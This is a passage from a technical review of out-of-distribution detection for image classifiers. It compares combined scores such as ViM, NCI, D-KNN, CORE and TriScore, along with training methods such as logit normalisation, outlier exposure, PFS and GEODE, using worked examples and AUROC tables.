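Contamination occurs when some images in an outlier set show classes that the classifier knows. A good detector should accept such images, but the test counts this as an error. Abrahao cites 2023 work by Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein on this problem in ImageNet benchmarks.

Suppose a share c of the supposed outliers have the same distribution as ID images, and let A be the detector's AUROC on the real outliers. Its measured AUROC is then

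(1 − c)A + c/2,

because ranking one ID image against another is a matter of chance. With c = 10% and A = 0.95, the measured value is 0.905.

The effect on FPR@95 can be much larger. If a test set has 10% contamination, a perfect detector that flags every real outlier has caught only 90% of the set. To reach 95%, it must also flag half of the contaminating images, and because these look like ordinary ID images, it must flag half of the ordinary ID images too. Its FPR@95 is therefore 50% under the later OpenOOD convention, even though its AUROC is still 0.95. Under the older convention, its FPR@95 is only 9.5%.

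Near sets are more at risk of contamination because their images resemble the training images, which can make a detector look as if it misses near outliers in particular. Removing the familiar classes helps, but it is possible to remove too many. Ray kept only 50 of CIFAR-100's classes, mostly flowers, fruit, insects and household items, and avoided classes related to those in CIFAR-10, such as bear and fox. A fox resembles a dog or a cat without being either, so a picture of one is a real near outlier. Leaving out such classes reduces contamination but also makes the test easier.

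### Detectors that have seen the test's style

Some methods train with extra images labelled as outliers, which may resemble the test outliers in ways unrelated to unfamiliar classes. Abrahao shows this with outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be uncertain about such extra images. The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, of maximum softmax probability for CIFAR-100 classifiers.

| Extra images | CIFAR-10 outliers | Tiny ImageNet outliers |
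|---|---|---|
| None | 77.56 | 80.86 |
| Other ImageNet classes | 77.38 | 99.92 |
| Places365 | 75.05 | 95.20 |

With extra images from other ImageNet classes, the detector recognised Tiny ImageNet outliers almost perfectly but did not improve on CIFAR-10 outliers. The extra classes don't overlap with Tiny ImageNet's, but both sets of images come from ImageNet. The network may have learned to recognise their common style, or traces left by collecting and resizing the images.

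The average over the two near sets rises from 79.21% to 88.65%, which looks like a general improvement in near detection, although all of the gain comes from one set. Using Places365 instead reduces the advantage on Tiny ImageNet, but Places365 is one of the benchmark's far sets, so using it would compromise the test on far outliers.

The same concern applies to Ray's average of 94.83%. The small network that produces the final score learned from 5,000 SVHN images of house numbers and 2,000 noise images, and two of the three test sets contain different images of the same kinds. A version trained with noise but without SVHN had an AUROC of 92.22% on SVHN, compared with 91.63% for an otherwise identical version trained with both, so training on SVHN may have made little difference in this case. The result on CIFAR-100 images, 90.79%, is still the better guide to how the detector would handle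 outliers unlike those it learned from.

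## Can a combined score cover both kinds?

As the two-signal example showed, a score that combines two signals can catch outliers that either signal alone would miss. How well this works on real classifiers depends on which signals a method combines and how it weights them.

### Adding what the logits leave out

ViM, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds information about the null space to a score based on logits. It takes the part of the feature outside the main directions in which ID features vary, called the residual r, and computes

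log Σ_c exp(z_c) − α‖r‖.

The first term is the negated energy. The constant α is the average largest logit of the training images divided by their average residual length, which gives the two terms similar sizes without using any outliers.

NECO, the detector developed from the NC5 hypothesis, scores a feature by its projection ratio. In some settings it multiplies this ratio by the maximum logit. The next table shows both methods applied to a three-class classifier with weight vectors of length 1. Its typical ID image has a maximum logit of 5 and a residual of length 1, so α is 5.

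| Feature | Largest logit | Residual length | ViM | Projection ratio | Ratio × largest logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID image | 5 | 1 | 0.0 | 0.98 | 4.90 |
| Outlier with a longer residual | 5 | 2 | −5.0 | 0.93 | 4.64 |
| Outlier with weaker logits | 3 | 1 | −2.0 | 0.95 | 2.85 |

The logits can't separate the first outlier from the ID image, and the residual length can't separate the second. ViM and the product both rank the two outliers below the ID image, but ViM ranks the first outlier lowest and the product ranks the second lowest. The rankings differ because the two formulas give different weight to a long residual relative to weak logits.

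### Changing the balance between angle and length

The maximum logit already combines angle and length, but in fixed proportions. Zhang and Xiang, in *Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, made the proportions adjustable with the score

λ × (largest cosine) + (feature norm).

They first divide each signal by its sum over ID data. Dividing by the ID average would rank images the same way, and an average ID image would then score λ + 1, or 4 when λ = 3. On that scale, an outlier with 80% of the average cosine and an average length scores 3.4, while one with 80% of the average length and an average cosine scores 3.8.

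Zhang and Xiang tested the score on CIFAR-100 with a WRN-40-2, a small convolutional network, which they trained with three different losses. The AUROCs below, in per cent, are averages over six out-of-distribution sets, none of them near: Textures, SVHN, Places365 and three sets of scenes.

| Training loss | Largest cosine | Feature norm | Maximum logit | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 81.78 | 56.93 | 80.96 | 82.34 |
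| Focal loss | 81.52 | 43.85 | 80.18 | 83.14 |
| Center loss | 78.96 | 64.88 | 78.98 | 80.34 |

The norm's 56.93% is close to what Abrahao predicts for far outliers, but collapse is unlikely to be the reason. Zhang and Xiang's measure of the spread within classes was 3,778 for this network, and it would be 0 under full collapse.

With focal loss, which gives hard training images more weight, the norm ranked outliers above ID images more often than not, but adding it to the cosine still gave better results than the cosine alone. This can happen if the two signals' errors tend to go in opposite directions. Suppose outliers lower the cosine by 1.27 standard deviations and raise the norm by 0.22, which gives AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.44. If the signals have a correlation of −0.5 within each group, adding 0.3 times the norm cancels some of the noise in the cosine and raises the AUROC to 0.83. Zhang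 and Xiang don't report the correlation, so this is only one possible explanation. Another is that the norm worked on some of the six sets and failed on others.

Liu and Qin use a similar sum in their detector, NCI. Its score is

‖w_c‖ cos(w_c, h − μ_G) + α‖h‖₁,

where c is the predicted class and ‖h‖₁ is the feature's L1 norm. The next table gives their AUROCs, in per cent, averaged over near and then far sets. SCALE is an energy score that rescales the feature before computing the logits.

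| Score | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| KNN | 90.6 / 93.0 | 71.1 / 90.2 |
| SCALE | 82.2 / 87.9 | 81.4 / 96.2 |
| ViM | 88.7 / 93.5 | 72.1 / 92.7 |
| NECO | 86.9 / 91.6 | 78.6 / 90.8 |
| NCI without the norm | 88.8 / 91.3 | 73.5 / 91.7 |
| NCI | 88.8 / 91.3 | 78.7 / 95.5 |

The norm made no difference on CIFAR-10, but it helped with both kinds of outlier on ImageNet. Used alone on ImageNet, it had an AUROC of 68.5% on near outliers and 85.8% on far ones, well above the near-chance result that Park and colleagues found with a contrastively trained ResNet-50. Abrahao's bound doesn't strictly cover this version of the norm, ‖h‖₁, because it also depends on how evenly a feature's activations are spread. When Liu and Qin added the ordinary norm instead, the average AUROC on near outliers rose only to 75.3%.

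The norm also raised the averages on Swin v2, a transformer, from 70.6% to 73.3% for near outliers and from 84.4% to 86.2% for far outliers. On a ViT-B/16, the gain was less than a point on near outliers, and SCALE was slightly better than NCI.

NCI is therefore a good compromise between the two benchmarks in the table, but KNN beats it on both near and far outliers for CIFAR-10, and SCALE beats it on both for ImageNet.

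Zhang and Xiang, like Liu and Qin, tune the weight on images of Gaussian noise, which avoids using the test outliers. But Müller and Hein found that noise and natural outliers can change feature length in opposite directions. A weight that works for noise could therefore be wrong for photographs.

### Putting a small signal on its own scale

A useful signal can have almost no effect on a score because its values are small. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* argues that this happens to the residual when KNN is used with collapsed classifiers. Most of the variation in ID features lies in a few principal directions, so those directions dominate the distance between two features, and an unusual residual hardly changes it.

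The paper's detector, D-KNN, splits each feature into a principal part and a residual part, adds the mean feature back to each, and rescales both to unit length. It then measures a KNN distance for each part, converts each distance to a z-score using its mean and standard deviation on ID data, and averages the two z-scores.

Suppose the principal distance of ID images has mean 0.50 and standard deviation 0.10, and the residual distance has mean 0.05 and standard deviation 0.01. An outlier has distances of 0.50 and 0.09. Its distance in the whole feature space is about √(0.50² + 0.09²) = 0.508, compared with 0.502 for a typical ID image, and this difference is much smaller than the normal variation among ID images. The outlier's z-scores are 0 and 4, so D-KNN gives it a score of 2, their average. If the two distances vary independently, that is 2.8 standard deviations above the ID average.

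On a CIFAR-100 classifier with a large convolutional network, WRN-28-10, D-KNN reduced FPR@95 for MNIST digits to 2.3%, from 31.3% with KNN. Only feature-based scores, such as KNN and Mahalanobis distance, had trouble with these digits. Energy had an FPR@95 of 0.01%, although the paper presents D-KNN as the solution to a general failure to detect simple images. The problem also depended on the network. On a DenseNet-101, FPR@95 was only 1.6% with KNN, and D-KNN raised it to 5.5%.

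The CIFAR experiments include no near outliers. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, D-KNN raised AUROC over KNN from 86.1% to 89.1% on NINCO, a near set, and from 83.5% to 85.7% on average over five far sets. ReAct, an energy score that first caps unusually large activations, scored higher on both, at 89.3% and 90.5%. D-KNN worked best when neither of its two distances dominated, with the weight parameter between 0.4 and 0.6 for CIFAR-10 and between 0.5 and 0.7 for ImageNet, so both distances seem to contribute.

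Its theorem offers little more support. It assumes a fixed gap between the average scores of ID images and outliers, then shows that false alarms vanish as the ID scores become less variable. But the chance of missing an outlier depends on how much the outliers' scores vary, and the theorem places no limit on that.

Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, use a residual in a different way. They remove from the feature h only its component along the predicted class's weight vector. The remainder, h_r, is therefore larger than the null-space part, since it can still include components along the other classes' weights. For each class they average h_r over some training images to get a typical direction m_c. The score is

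z-score of the negated energy + z-score of cos(h_r, m_c).

Suppose a classifier has two classes with weight vectors (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0). An in-distribution (ID) image has the feature (4, 3, 0) and an outlier has (4, 0, 3). Both have the same logits and therefore the same energy. The parts of their features that don't affect the logits are (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3). If the typical direction of this part for class 1 is (0, 1, 0), the cosines with it are 1 and 0. Subtracting an ID mean of 0.7 and dividing by a standard deviation of 0.2 gives 1.5 and −3.5, which separates the two images clearly.

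Yang and colleagues say the two signals fail almost independently because they come from perpendicular parts of the feature. But perpendicular vectors can still give correlated scores, and energy also depends on h_r through the logits of the other classes. The measured correlation on ID images was below 0.1 in three of their five networks, but 0.32 and 0.49 in the other two.

The second signal also requires incomplete collapse. Under exact collapse with μ_G = 0, an ID feature lies along its class weight, so h_r is zero and has no direction. If μ_G is nonzero but perpendicular to the class weights, h_r equals μ_G for every class and so contains no class-specific information.

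D-KNN and CORE both estimate their ID means and standard deviations from training images, which can be more tightly clustered than new ID images. If the residual signal has a standard deviation of 0.01 on training images but 0.02 on new ones, its z-scores vary twice as much as intended, which doubles its weight in the combined score. Calibrating on held-out ID images would avoid this.

### How a weak signal dilutes a strong one

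Equal weights are harmful when one signal barely separates the outliers that appear from in-distribution inputs. Suppose two independent signals are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and outliers shift their means by d₁ and d₂. The first signal alone has an AUROC of Φ(d₁/√2), and the sum has an AUROC of Φ((d₁ + d₂)/2). Adding the second signal with equal weight therefore helps only if d₂ is more than about 0.41 times d₁.

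CORE shows this effect on SSB-hard, a near set for ImageNet. With a ResNet-50, energy alone had an AUROC of 70.3%, but combining it with the residual signal at equal weight lowered this to 67.6%. In the simple model above, these figures correspond to d₁ = 0.75 and d₂ = 0.16, so the residual signal alone would have an AUROC of about 55%. The best weights are proportional to these shifts, nearly 5 to 1 in favour of energy, and would give an AUROC of about 70.7%, less than half a point above energy alone.

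The same weights would leave much of the residual signal unused on other outliers. On ImageNet-O, energy reached 75.0% with the same network, and the combination reached 92.9%. Choosing weights that suit both sets requires knowing which outliers will appear.

Averaged over all outlier sets, however, combining helped in every network that Yang and colleagues tested. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

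| Training set and network | Energy alone | Residual direction alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 80.3 | 75.3 | 82.1 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-40-2 | 77.2 | 76.3 | 80.8 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 82.0 | 84.3 | 86.7 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 79.3 | 82.3 | 84.3 |
| ImageNet, Swin-B | 84.0 | 88.2 | 90.7 |

The sum can miss an image with one unfamiliar signal, because a very familiar value of the other can cancel it. Yang and colleagues' description of the sum as flagging an image if either signal is unusual is therefore not quite right. Taking the smaller of the two z-scores would come closer to doing that. They tested a smooth version of this minimum, which had an average AUROC of 83.8%, compared with 84.9% for the sum. In the two-signal example, a sum works better than an extreme value, such as the minimum, when outliers shift both signals, but worse when they shift only one.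 The sum's higher AUROC therefore suggests that many real outliers shift both.

*TriScore* chooses the weights separately for each image to reduce dilution. It combines energy with two signals that need extra computation. One estimates how far the feature would have to move before the predicted class no longer scored above the closest competing classes. The other measures how much the predicted probabilities change when the image is flipped or slightly cropped. *TriScore* converts all three to z-scores, signed so that higher values mean a less familiar image.

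Each signal j has a threshold κ_j at a high percentile of its values on held-out ID images, the 90th for energy and the 70th for the others. Its weight is proportional to

exp(max(0, s_j − κ_j)/0.6),

where s_j is the z-score. If the ID scores are normally distributed, the thresholds are 1.28, 0.52 and 0.52. An image with z-scores of 0.5, 2.0 and 0.2 exceeds only the second threshold, by 1.48. The weights are then 0.07, 0.85 and 0.07, and the score is 1.76. An equal average would give 0.90.

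Variable weights did not improve the detection of ordinary outliers. The AUROC, averaged over four ImageNet networks, was 82.7% with variable weights and 82.9% with equal ones. Variable weights did help with TriScore's main purpose, detecting images altered to fool the classifier, where they raised the AUROC from 61.9% to 65.8%.

The paper's results for removing signals are harder to interpret because two tables give different scores for the distance-to-competitor signal alone on ordinary outliers. One reports an average AUROC of 76.8%, which would make adding the other two signals clearly worthwhile. The other reports 84.5%, which would mean that adding them made detection worse. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

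### Testing each statistic separately

A detector can test each signal separately instead of adding them, and flag any image that fails a test. Each test compares the image with n held-out ID images. Its p-value is (1 + m)/(n + 1), where m is the number of those images that are at least as unusual on that signal. Each test needs a stricter threshold than it would alone, as with the maximum in the two-signal example. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error rate by the number of tests. To keep the false alarm rate at or below 5%, a detector with two tests flags an image if either p-value is at most 2.5%.

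The next table extends the two-signal example to k signals, again with 5% false alarms. In the middle columns, an outlier shifts one signal by two standard deviations. In the last two columns, it shifts every signal by 2/√k standard deviations, which keeps the total distance the same.

| Number of signals | One shifted: separate tests | One shifted: sum | All shifted: separate tests | All shifted: sum |
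|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| 2 | 53% | 41% | 50% | 64% |
| 3 | 47% | 31% | 42% | 64% |
| 10 | 31% | 16% | 23% | 64% |
| 100 | 14% | 7% | 10% | 64% |

Separate tests are better at detecting outliers that disturb only one signal, but each additional test makes the others less sensitive. Adding an irrelevant statistic weakens detection with either method. Stricter thresholds also require more ID data. With 100 tests, a p-value must be 0.0005 or less to flag an input, which requires at least 1,999 held-out images.

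The correction is still valid when the signals are correlated, but it becomes too cautious. If the two tests use energy and the maximum logit, which are almost the same score in a confident classifier, the detector flags only about 2.5% of ID images and misses outliers it could have caught. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is slightly less strict, since with two tests it also flags an image when both p-values are at most 5%. In the table's two-signal row, this adds about one percentage point when both signals shift and almost nothing when only one does.

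A detector that runs separate tests still uses a single score to accept or reject an image, because it flags the image when the smallest p-value is below a threshold. Keeping the full list of statistics is useful because it can indicate what kind of outlier the detector has found. Jaziri and colleagues use a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, to collect several statistics at different noise levels. They use these statistics both to detect outliers and to distinguish between types.

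### Does any combination lead on both kinds?

CORE has the broadest test of one combination across architectures. The next table gives its average results on near sets and then far sets, in per cent. For ImageNet, the near sets are SSB-hard and NINCO, as in OpenOOD v1.5. Yang and colleagues also count ImageNet-O as near, but its images were chosen because they fooled a ResNet-50, which puts scores based on that network's confidence at a disadvantage. The last two columns give the best score that doesn't combine signals.

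| Training set and network | Energy | CORE | Best single signal, near | Best single signal, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 79.8 / 80.5 | 78.4 / 83.3 | 79.9 (maximum logit) | 84.5 (CoRP) |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-40-2 | 78.3 / 76.8 | 77.6 / 81.9 | 78.5 (maximum logit) | 82.4 (Mahalanobis, unit length) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 74.9 / 86.3 | 75.1 / 90.1 | 77.8 (SCALE) | 92.0 (ReAct) |
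| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 74.7 / 81.3 | 76.8 / 86.8 | 77.8 (Mahalanobis, unit length) | 86.3 (Mahalanobis, unit length) |
| ImageNet, Swin-B | 81.8 / 85.2 | 87.0 / 91.9 | 85.4 (Mahalanobis, unit length) | 90.2 (Mahalanobis) |

CORE beats the best single signal on both kinds of outlier only with Swin-B. But the best single signal changes from row to row, and a user would have to know in advance which one to choose. Averaged over the five networks, CORE ranks first of the seventeen scores on both kinds, with 79.0% on near outliers and 86.8% on far ones. Its leads are small, but the second-best score is different for each kind. It is the maximum logit for near outliers, at 78.3%, and Mahalanobis distance on unit-length features for far ones, at 85.6%.

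The comparison is somewhat unfair to scores that need a lot of ID data, because on ImageNet every method that needed ID examples got only about 1% of the training set. With the full training set, KNN's average AUROC on the ViT-B/16 rises from 44.8% to 77.8%, still below CORE's 85.1%.

A second comparison, in TriScore, covers four other ImageNet networks and includes two strong detectors that Yang and colleagues didn't test, GEN and CADRef. GEN computes a generalised form of entropy from the predicted probabilities alone. CADRef measures how a feature differs from what is usual for its predicted class, taking the directions of the class weights into account. The table again gives near and far AUROCs.

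| Score | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEN | 76.9 / 89.8 | 89.2 / 96.5 | 76.3 / 91.3 | 79.0 / 91.0 |
| CADRef | 79.7 / 96.3 | 83.6 / 96.3 | 78.1 / 92.3 | 78.2 / 92.5 |
| ViM | 72.1 / 92.7 | 83.9 / 96.6 | 77.0 / 92.8 | 75.2 / 93.2 |
| NCI | 78.7 / 95.5 | 73.5 / 91.0 | 73.7 / 88.9 | 75.9 / 90.1 |
| TriScore | 75.0 / 85.0 | 85.1 / 93.4 | 73.4 / 86.6 | 76.5 / 86.2 |

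GEN, which uses a single signal, beats TriScore on both kinds of outlier with all four networks. ViM is consistently strong on far outliers but not on near ones. NCI does well with ResNet-50 but falls almost 16 points behind GEN on near outliers with RegNet, so its compromise between angle and length doesn't work for every architecture. On average, GEN scores highest on near outliers, at 80.3%, and CADRef scores highest on far ones, at 94.3%. CADRef is only 0.4 points behind GEN on near outliers, which makes it the best overall choice in this comparison.

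No published experiment here compares CORE with GEN or CADRef, but the CORE and CADRef papers both test a ResNet-50 on SSB-hard, NINCO and three of the same far sets. Their results for energy differ by only about one point, which allows a rough comparison. CORE averages 75.1% on near outliers and 93.9% on far ones, compared with 79.7% and 96.3% for CADRef. CORE may therefore rank first in its own paper partly because of which competitors the paper included.

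## Can training make one score work on both kinds?

A combined score can only use the features that the network already computes, but training can change those features so that an existing score detects outliers it used to miss. To cover both kinds, training has to make the same score better at detecting near and far outliers, or at least better at one without making it worse at the other. If training improves one score on near outliers and a different score on far outliers, whoever uses the detector still has to choose between the two scores.

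### Taking length out of the loss

Once a network classifies a training image correctly, doubling all the logits lowers the cross-entropy loss, so ordinary training rewards long logit vectors. Logit normalisation, which Wei and colleagues proposed in 2022, removes this reward by computing the loss from z/(τ‖z‖), where z is the logit vector and τ is a fixed constant. The logits (3, 0, 0) and (30, 0, 0) then have the same loss, and the network can lower the loss only by changing the direction of the logit vector.

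Standard scores still use the raw logits, whose scale the loss no longer controls. When Abrahao trained an ImageNet-200 classifier this way, maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 81.02% on near outliers, about two points lower than with ordinary training. The energy score's AUROC fell from 82.50% to 29.67%, well below chance.

Very small logits could explain this difference. Suppose an ID image has logits (0.2, −0.1, −0.1) and an outlier has (0.15, 0.1, 0.1). The ID image correctly gets the higher maximum softmax probability (0.40 versus 0.34), but the outlier gets the higher negated energy (1.22 versus 1.11). When logits are this small, energy depends mostly on their average, which doesn't affect softmax probabilities. Abrahao doesn't report the logits, so this is only a possibility.

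Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, replace τ‖z‖ with the feature's average distance to the decision boundaries between the predicted class m and the other classes,

D = 1/(C−1) × Σ_{c≠m} |z_m − z_c| / ‖w_m − w_c‖.

They argue that the original method pulls features towards the origin, whereas theirs doesn't. This is doubtful because, ignoring the biases, doubling a feature's length changes neither loss, so neither loss directly rewards short features. They also found that features trained with the original method varied along fewer directions, which is better evidence of a problem with that method.

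The next table gives AUROC on near and then far outliers, in per cent, for three of the six scores they tested on ResNet-18s.

| Training set | Score | Ordinary training | Extended logit normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Maximum softmax probability | 88.03 / 90.73 | 92.89 / 96.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | KNN | 90.64 / 92.96 | 92.56 / 96.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | SCALE | 82.62 / 86.46 | 92.36 / 96.94 |
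| CIFAR-100 | Maximum softmax probability | 80.27 / 77.76 | 79.68 / 84.51 |
| CIFAR-100 | KNN | 80.18 / 82.40 | 80.12 / 82.84 |
| CIFAR-100 | SCALE | 80.99 / 81.42 | 78.86 / 84.92 |
| ImageNet-200 | Maximum softmax probability | 83.34 / 90.13 | 83.06 / 93.58 |
| ImageNet-200 | KNN | 81.57 / 93.16 | 82.73 / 96.08 |
| ImageNet-200 | SCALE | 84.84 / 93.98 | 80.84 / 95.21 |

On CIFAR-10, all six scores improved on both kinds of outlier. On CIFAR-100, all six improved on far outliers but got worse on near ones, by 0.06 points for KNN up to 2.7 for ReAct. Results on ImageNet-200 were mixed, and SCALE lost four points on near outliers.

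The KNN score benefited most consistently from the method. It got better at detecting both near and far outliers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200. On CIFAR-100, it improved slightly on far outliers and hardly changed on near ones.

Differences between implementations can be as large as these gains. Ding and colleagues report that the original logit normalisation on CIFAR-10 reached an AUROC of 92.33% on near outliers with maximum softmax probability, while Abrahao's rerun reached 89.74%.

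### Showing the network real outliers

Outlier exposure, which trains the network to be uncertain about extra images from outside its classes, adds a penalty for each of these images,

−(1/C) Σ_c log p_c,

where p_c is the predicted probability of class c. It is smallest when all the probabilities, and therefore all the logits, are equal. In a collapsed classifier without biases, this means that the class part h_W of the feature is zero, while the null-space part h_⊥ can have any length.

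If every outlier reached this ideal, KNN would improve along with the logit scores, because each outlier would be at least one ID feature length away from the training features. In Abrahao's CIFAR-10 experiment, the AUROC on near outliers rose from 88.03% to 94.91% with maximum softmax probability and from 87.58% to 93.44% with energy, but fell from 90.64% to 88.93% with KNN. It also seems to have fallen with SCALE, from 82.55% to 78.49%, but the paper lists the same AUROC and FPR@95 for a different method, MixOE, so this figure could be a copying error.

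Abrahao grouped the extra images by their highest cosine similarity to any class mean and trained separately on each group to find out which images help most. The AUROCs are for detecting near outliers using maximum softmax probability, and accuracy is for ID images. Both are in per cent.

| Largest cosine | Extra images | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra images | 0 | 88.03 | 95.22 |
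| 0.5 to 0.7 | 1,289 | 88.82 | 87.93 |
| 0.7 to 0.85 | 15,526 | 93.99 | 93.68 |
| 0.85 to 1 | 13,035 | 94.45 | 94.41 |
| All | 29,850 | 94.14 | 94.24 |

Abrahao concludes that images near the edge of the ID classes drive nearly all the gain, and calls outlier exposure "boundary calibration". The group with the highest cosines helped most, but the middle group helped almost as much. The lowest group barely helped, but it was also less than a tenth the size of either of the others, so the experiment can't separate the effect of cosine from the effect of the number of images.

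"Boundary" is also a confusing name for the best group, because its images point towards a class mean rather than a decision boundary. Their cosines are above 0.85, whereas an image halfway between two class means would have a cosine of 0.67. In the ordinary network, these outliers would be the hardest to detect with an angular score. Outlier exposure apparently trains the network to treat such images differently, which isn't possible with fixed features.

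The 94.91% is probably inflated, because CIFAR-10's near group includes Tiny ImageNet, which accounted for all of outlier exposure's near-outlier gain on CIFAR-100.

### Moving outliers into the null space

Outlier exposure leaves the null-space part of an outlier's feature free. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Pursuing Feature Separation Based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use that space deliberately. Their method, which Abrahao calls PFS, adds a penalty on each extra outlier,

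(1/C) Σ_c |cos(h, w_c)|,

which is zero only when the feature is perpendicular to every class weight. A second term rewards ID features for aligning with the weight of their own class. At test time, the score is the maximum softmax probability plus the same average of absolute cosines. Under exact collapse, this average is 2/C for an ID image and 0 for an outlier in the null space, so the added term can contribute at most 0.2 with ten classes and 0.02 with a hundred.

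In tests by Wu and colleagues, PFS improved on outlier exposure alone for both far and near outliers, using one score. On far outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier, it lowered the FPR@95 from 37.77% to 29.47%. The improvements were smaller on near outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier, from 25.05% to 24.60% on CIFAR-100 images and from 19.55% to 17.65% on Tiny ImageNet. However, the extra images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which both CIFAR datasets were drawn, so this shared source may also have improved the results on CIFAR-100 outliers.

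The results of Abrahao's reimplementation of PFS depended heavily on the score. On near outliers for CIFAR-10, it had an AUROC of 93.75% with maximum softmax probability but only 14.38% with KNN. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 87.86% and 19.84%. If these results are right, PFS helps scores based on the logits but makes KNN worse than chance when its score is read in the usual direction.

Abrahao explains the failure with Theorem 4. Suppose an ID feature of length r lies in the class subspace and an outlier's feature of length q lies in the null space. The two vectors are perpendicular, so their inner product is zero and

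‖h_ID − h_out‖² = r² + q² − 2 h_ID·h_out = r² + q².

The outlier is the same distance, √(r² + q²), from every ID feature. According to Abrahao, this removes the differences in distance that KNN relies on.

But, as noted earlier, KNN works as long as outliers are farther from the training features than new ID images are, and equal distances don't prevent that. Two ID features of length r at an angle θ are r√(2 − 2cos θ) apart. For this to exceed √(r² + q²), we would need

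cos θ < (1 − q²/r²)/2.

θ has to be more than 90° if the outlier's feature is as long as an ID feature, and more than 60° even if it is at the origin. In a tightly clustered class, a new ID image would have training features much closer than that, so KNN should have an AUROC near 1 under the theorem's geometry.

The measured features only partly match the theorem's assumptions. PFS moved outliers into the null space, leaving just 7.3% of their squared length in the class subspace. But only 60.7% of the squared length of ID features was in the class subspace, so the two groups needn't be perpendicular. At the reported average lengths of 4.51 for ID features and 3.55 for outliers, an outlier could come no closer than about 2.6 to an ID feature. A new ID image whose feature has average length would be farther than that from its nearest training features only if its cosines with them were below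 about 0.83, which is low for a collapsed classifier.

Something else therefore probably contributed to the inversion. For example, if the outliers form a very tight cluster and KNN uses the 50th nearest neighbour, as few as fifty misplaced training images in that cluster would make all the outliers look in-distribution. The KNN calculation could also contain a mistake. Plotting each group's distances to its nearest training features would help distinguish these explanations.

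Distances in Wu and colleagues' network also suggest that the inversion isn't inevitable. After training with PFS, ID features were on average 1.47 from the class means and outliers were 6.18 away, compared with 2.31 and 3.08 after ordinary training. These averages are for a different network and different outliers, but they are what one would expect if PFS improved KNN.

### Making outliers from ID features

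Collecting extra images is laborious, and the results depend on how closely those images resemble the test outliers. *BootOOD* instead makes synthetic outliers by mixing the features of two ID images from different classes. With ten classes, the point halfway between two centred class means is only two thirds as far from the origin as the means themselves, so the mixtures already tend to have small radii. Training shrinks these radii further using a radius head, an extra output layer trained to classify each mixture by its target radius. Another penalty discourages the mixtures from aligning with the class weights. At test time, the detector discards the radius head and uses an ordinary score.

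As written, the algorithm chooses the target radius at random, regardless of the mixture, so the head cannot predict its target from the feature. The separate penalty on the difference in radius acts, on average, like a single target at the mean radius. Even so, *BootOOD* reports worse detection on CIFAR-100 with one radius than with four, so the implementation may differ from the description.

The next table gives its AUROCs on near outliers, in per cent. Entropy here measures how evenly the predicted probabilities are spread over the classes.

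| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature norm | 92.40 | 43.09 | 74.75 |
| Entropy | 88.32 | 83.09 | 82.95 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 89.17 | 82.31 | 84.16 |

The headline results use a different score for each training set: the feature norm for CIFAR-10, entropy for CIFAR-100 and maximum softmax probability for ImageNet-200. This makes the method look more consistent than any single score was. The feature norm, which the training targets directly, did best on CIFAR-10 but worse than chance on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 result is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of those features, in which ID images have larger norms than outliers and the two groups overlap only slightly.

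Maximum softmax probability was more reliable, with AUROCs above 82% on all three. But the main results cover only near outliers, so they can't show that training made this score work on both near and far outliers.

### How GEODE sets a length for each outlier

GEODE, the method Abrahao's paper is named after, also makes synthetic outliers, but it does so by shuffling the values of each coordinate separately within a batch of ID features. This breaks up the combinations of values that identify a class. For example, if two ID images of different classes have features (5, 5, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 5, 5), shuffling can produce (5, 0, 5, 0), the outlier from the earlier four-neuron example.

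The method then computes s, the largest cosine between the synthetic feature and any class mean, and sets a target length

t = s² × α × r_ID,

where r_ID is a running average of the ID feature lengths and α is usually 0.2. In the example, r_ID is 7.07 and the cosine with each class mean is 25/50 = 0.5. The target is therefore 0.5² × 0.2 × 7.07 = 0.35. The penalty is the squared difference from the actual length, (7.07 − 0.35)² = 45.1, averaged over the synthetic outliers and added to the cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, a further term penalises ID features that are shorter than r_ID.

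Abrahao lets the target depend on s to avoid disturbing features near the classes, which KNN uses. This gives only modest protection, because even a synthetic outlier that points exactly at a class mean gets a target of only a fifth of the ID length. By Theorem 3, such a feature would move 20% less than if its target were zero.

The synthetic outliers also seem quite different from the extra images that worked best in the outlier exposure experiment. In the ordinary ResNet-18, the synthetic outliers' largest cosine averaged 0.096, compared with 0.719 for real near outliers. A target length does little to change their direction, so reproducing the effect of those images doesn't explain GEODE's results.

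GEODE may mostly penalise the length of ID features. Its targets are so short that the penalty is close to the average squared length of the shuffled features. Shuffling only moves values between vectors, so this average is the same as for the original features, apart from sampling variation. In the example, the original pair and the shuffled pair each have a total squared length of 100. The network therefore can't shorten the synthetic outliers, on average, without shortening the ID features too.

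The unconstrained features model contains the same kind of penalty, which removes any part of a feature that doesn't help classification. Abrahao's measurements fit this explanation. Without the extra term for ID features, GEODE raised the share of squared length in the class subspace from 72.2% to 94.2% for ID images and from 65.3% to 93.0% for outliers. Features became shorter in both groups, but more so for outliers, which widened the gap between the average lengths from 0.32 to 0.74. Applying an equally strong penalty to unshuffled features would show whether the shuffling matters.

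### What GEODE improves

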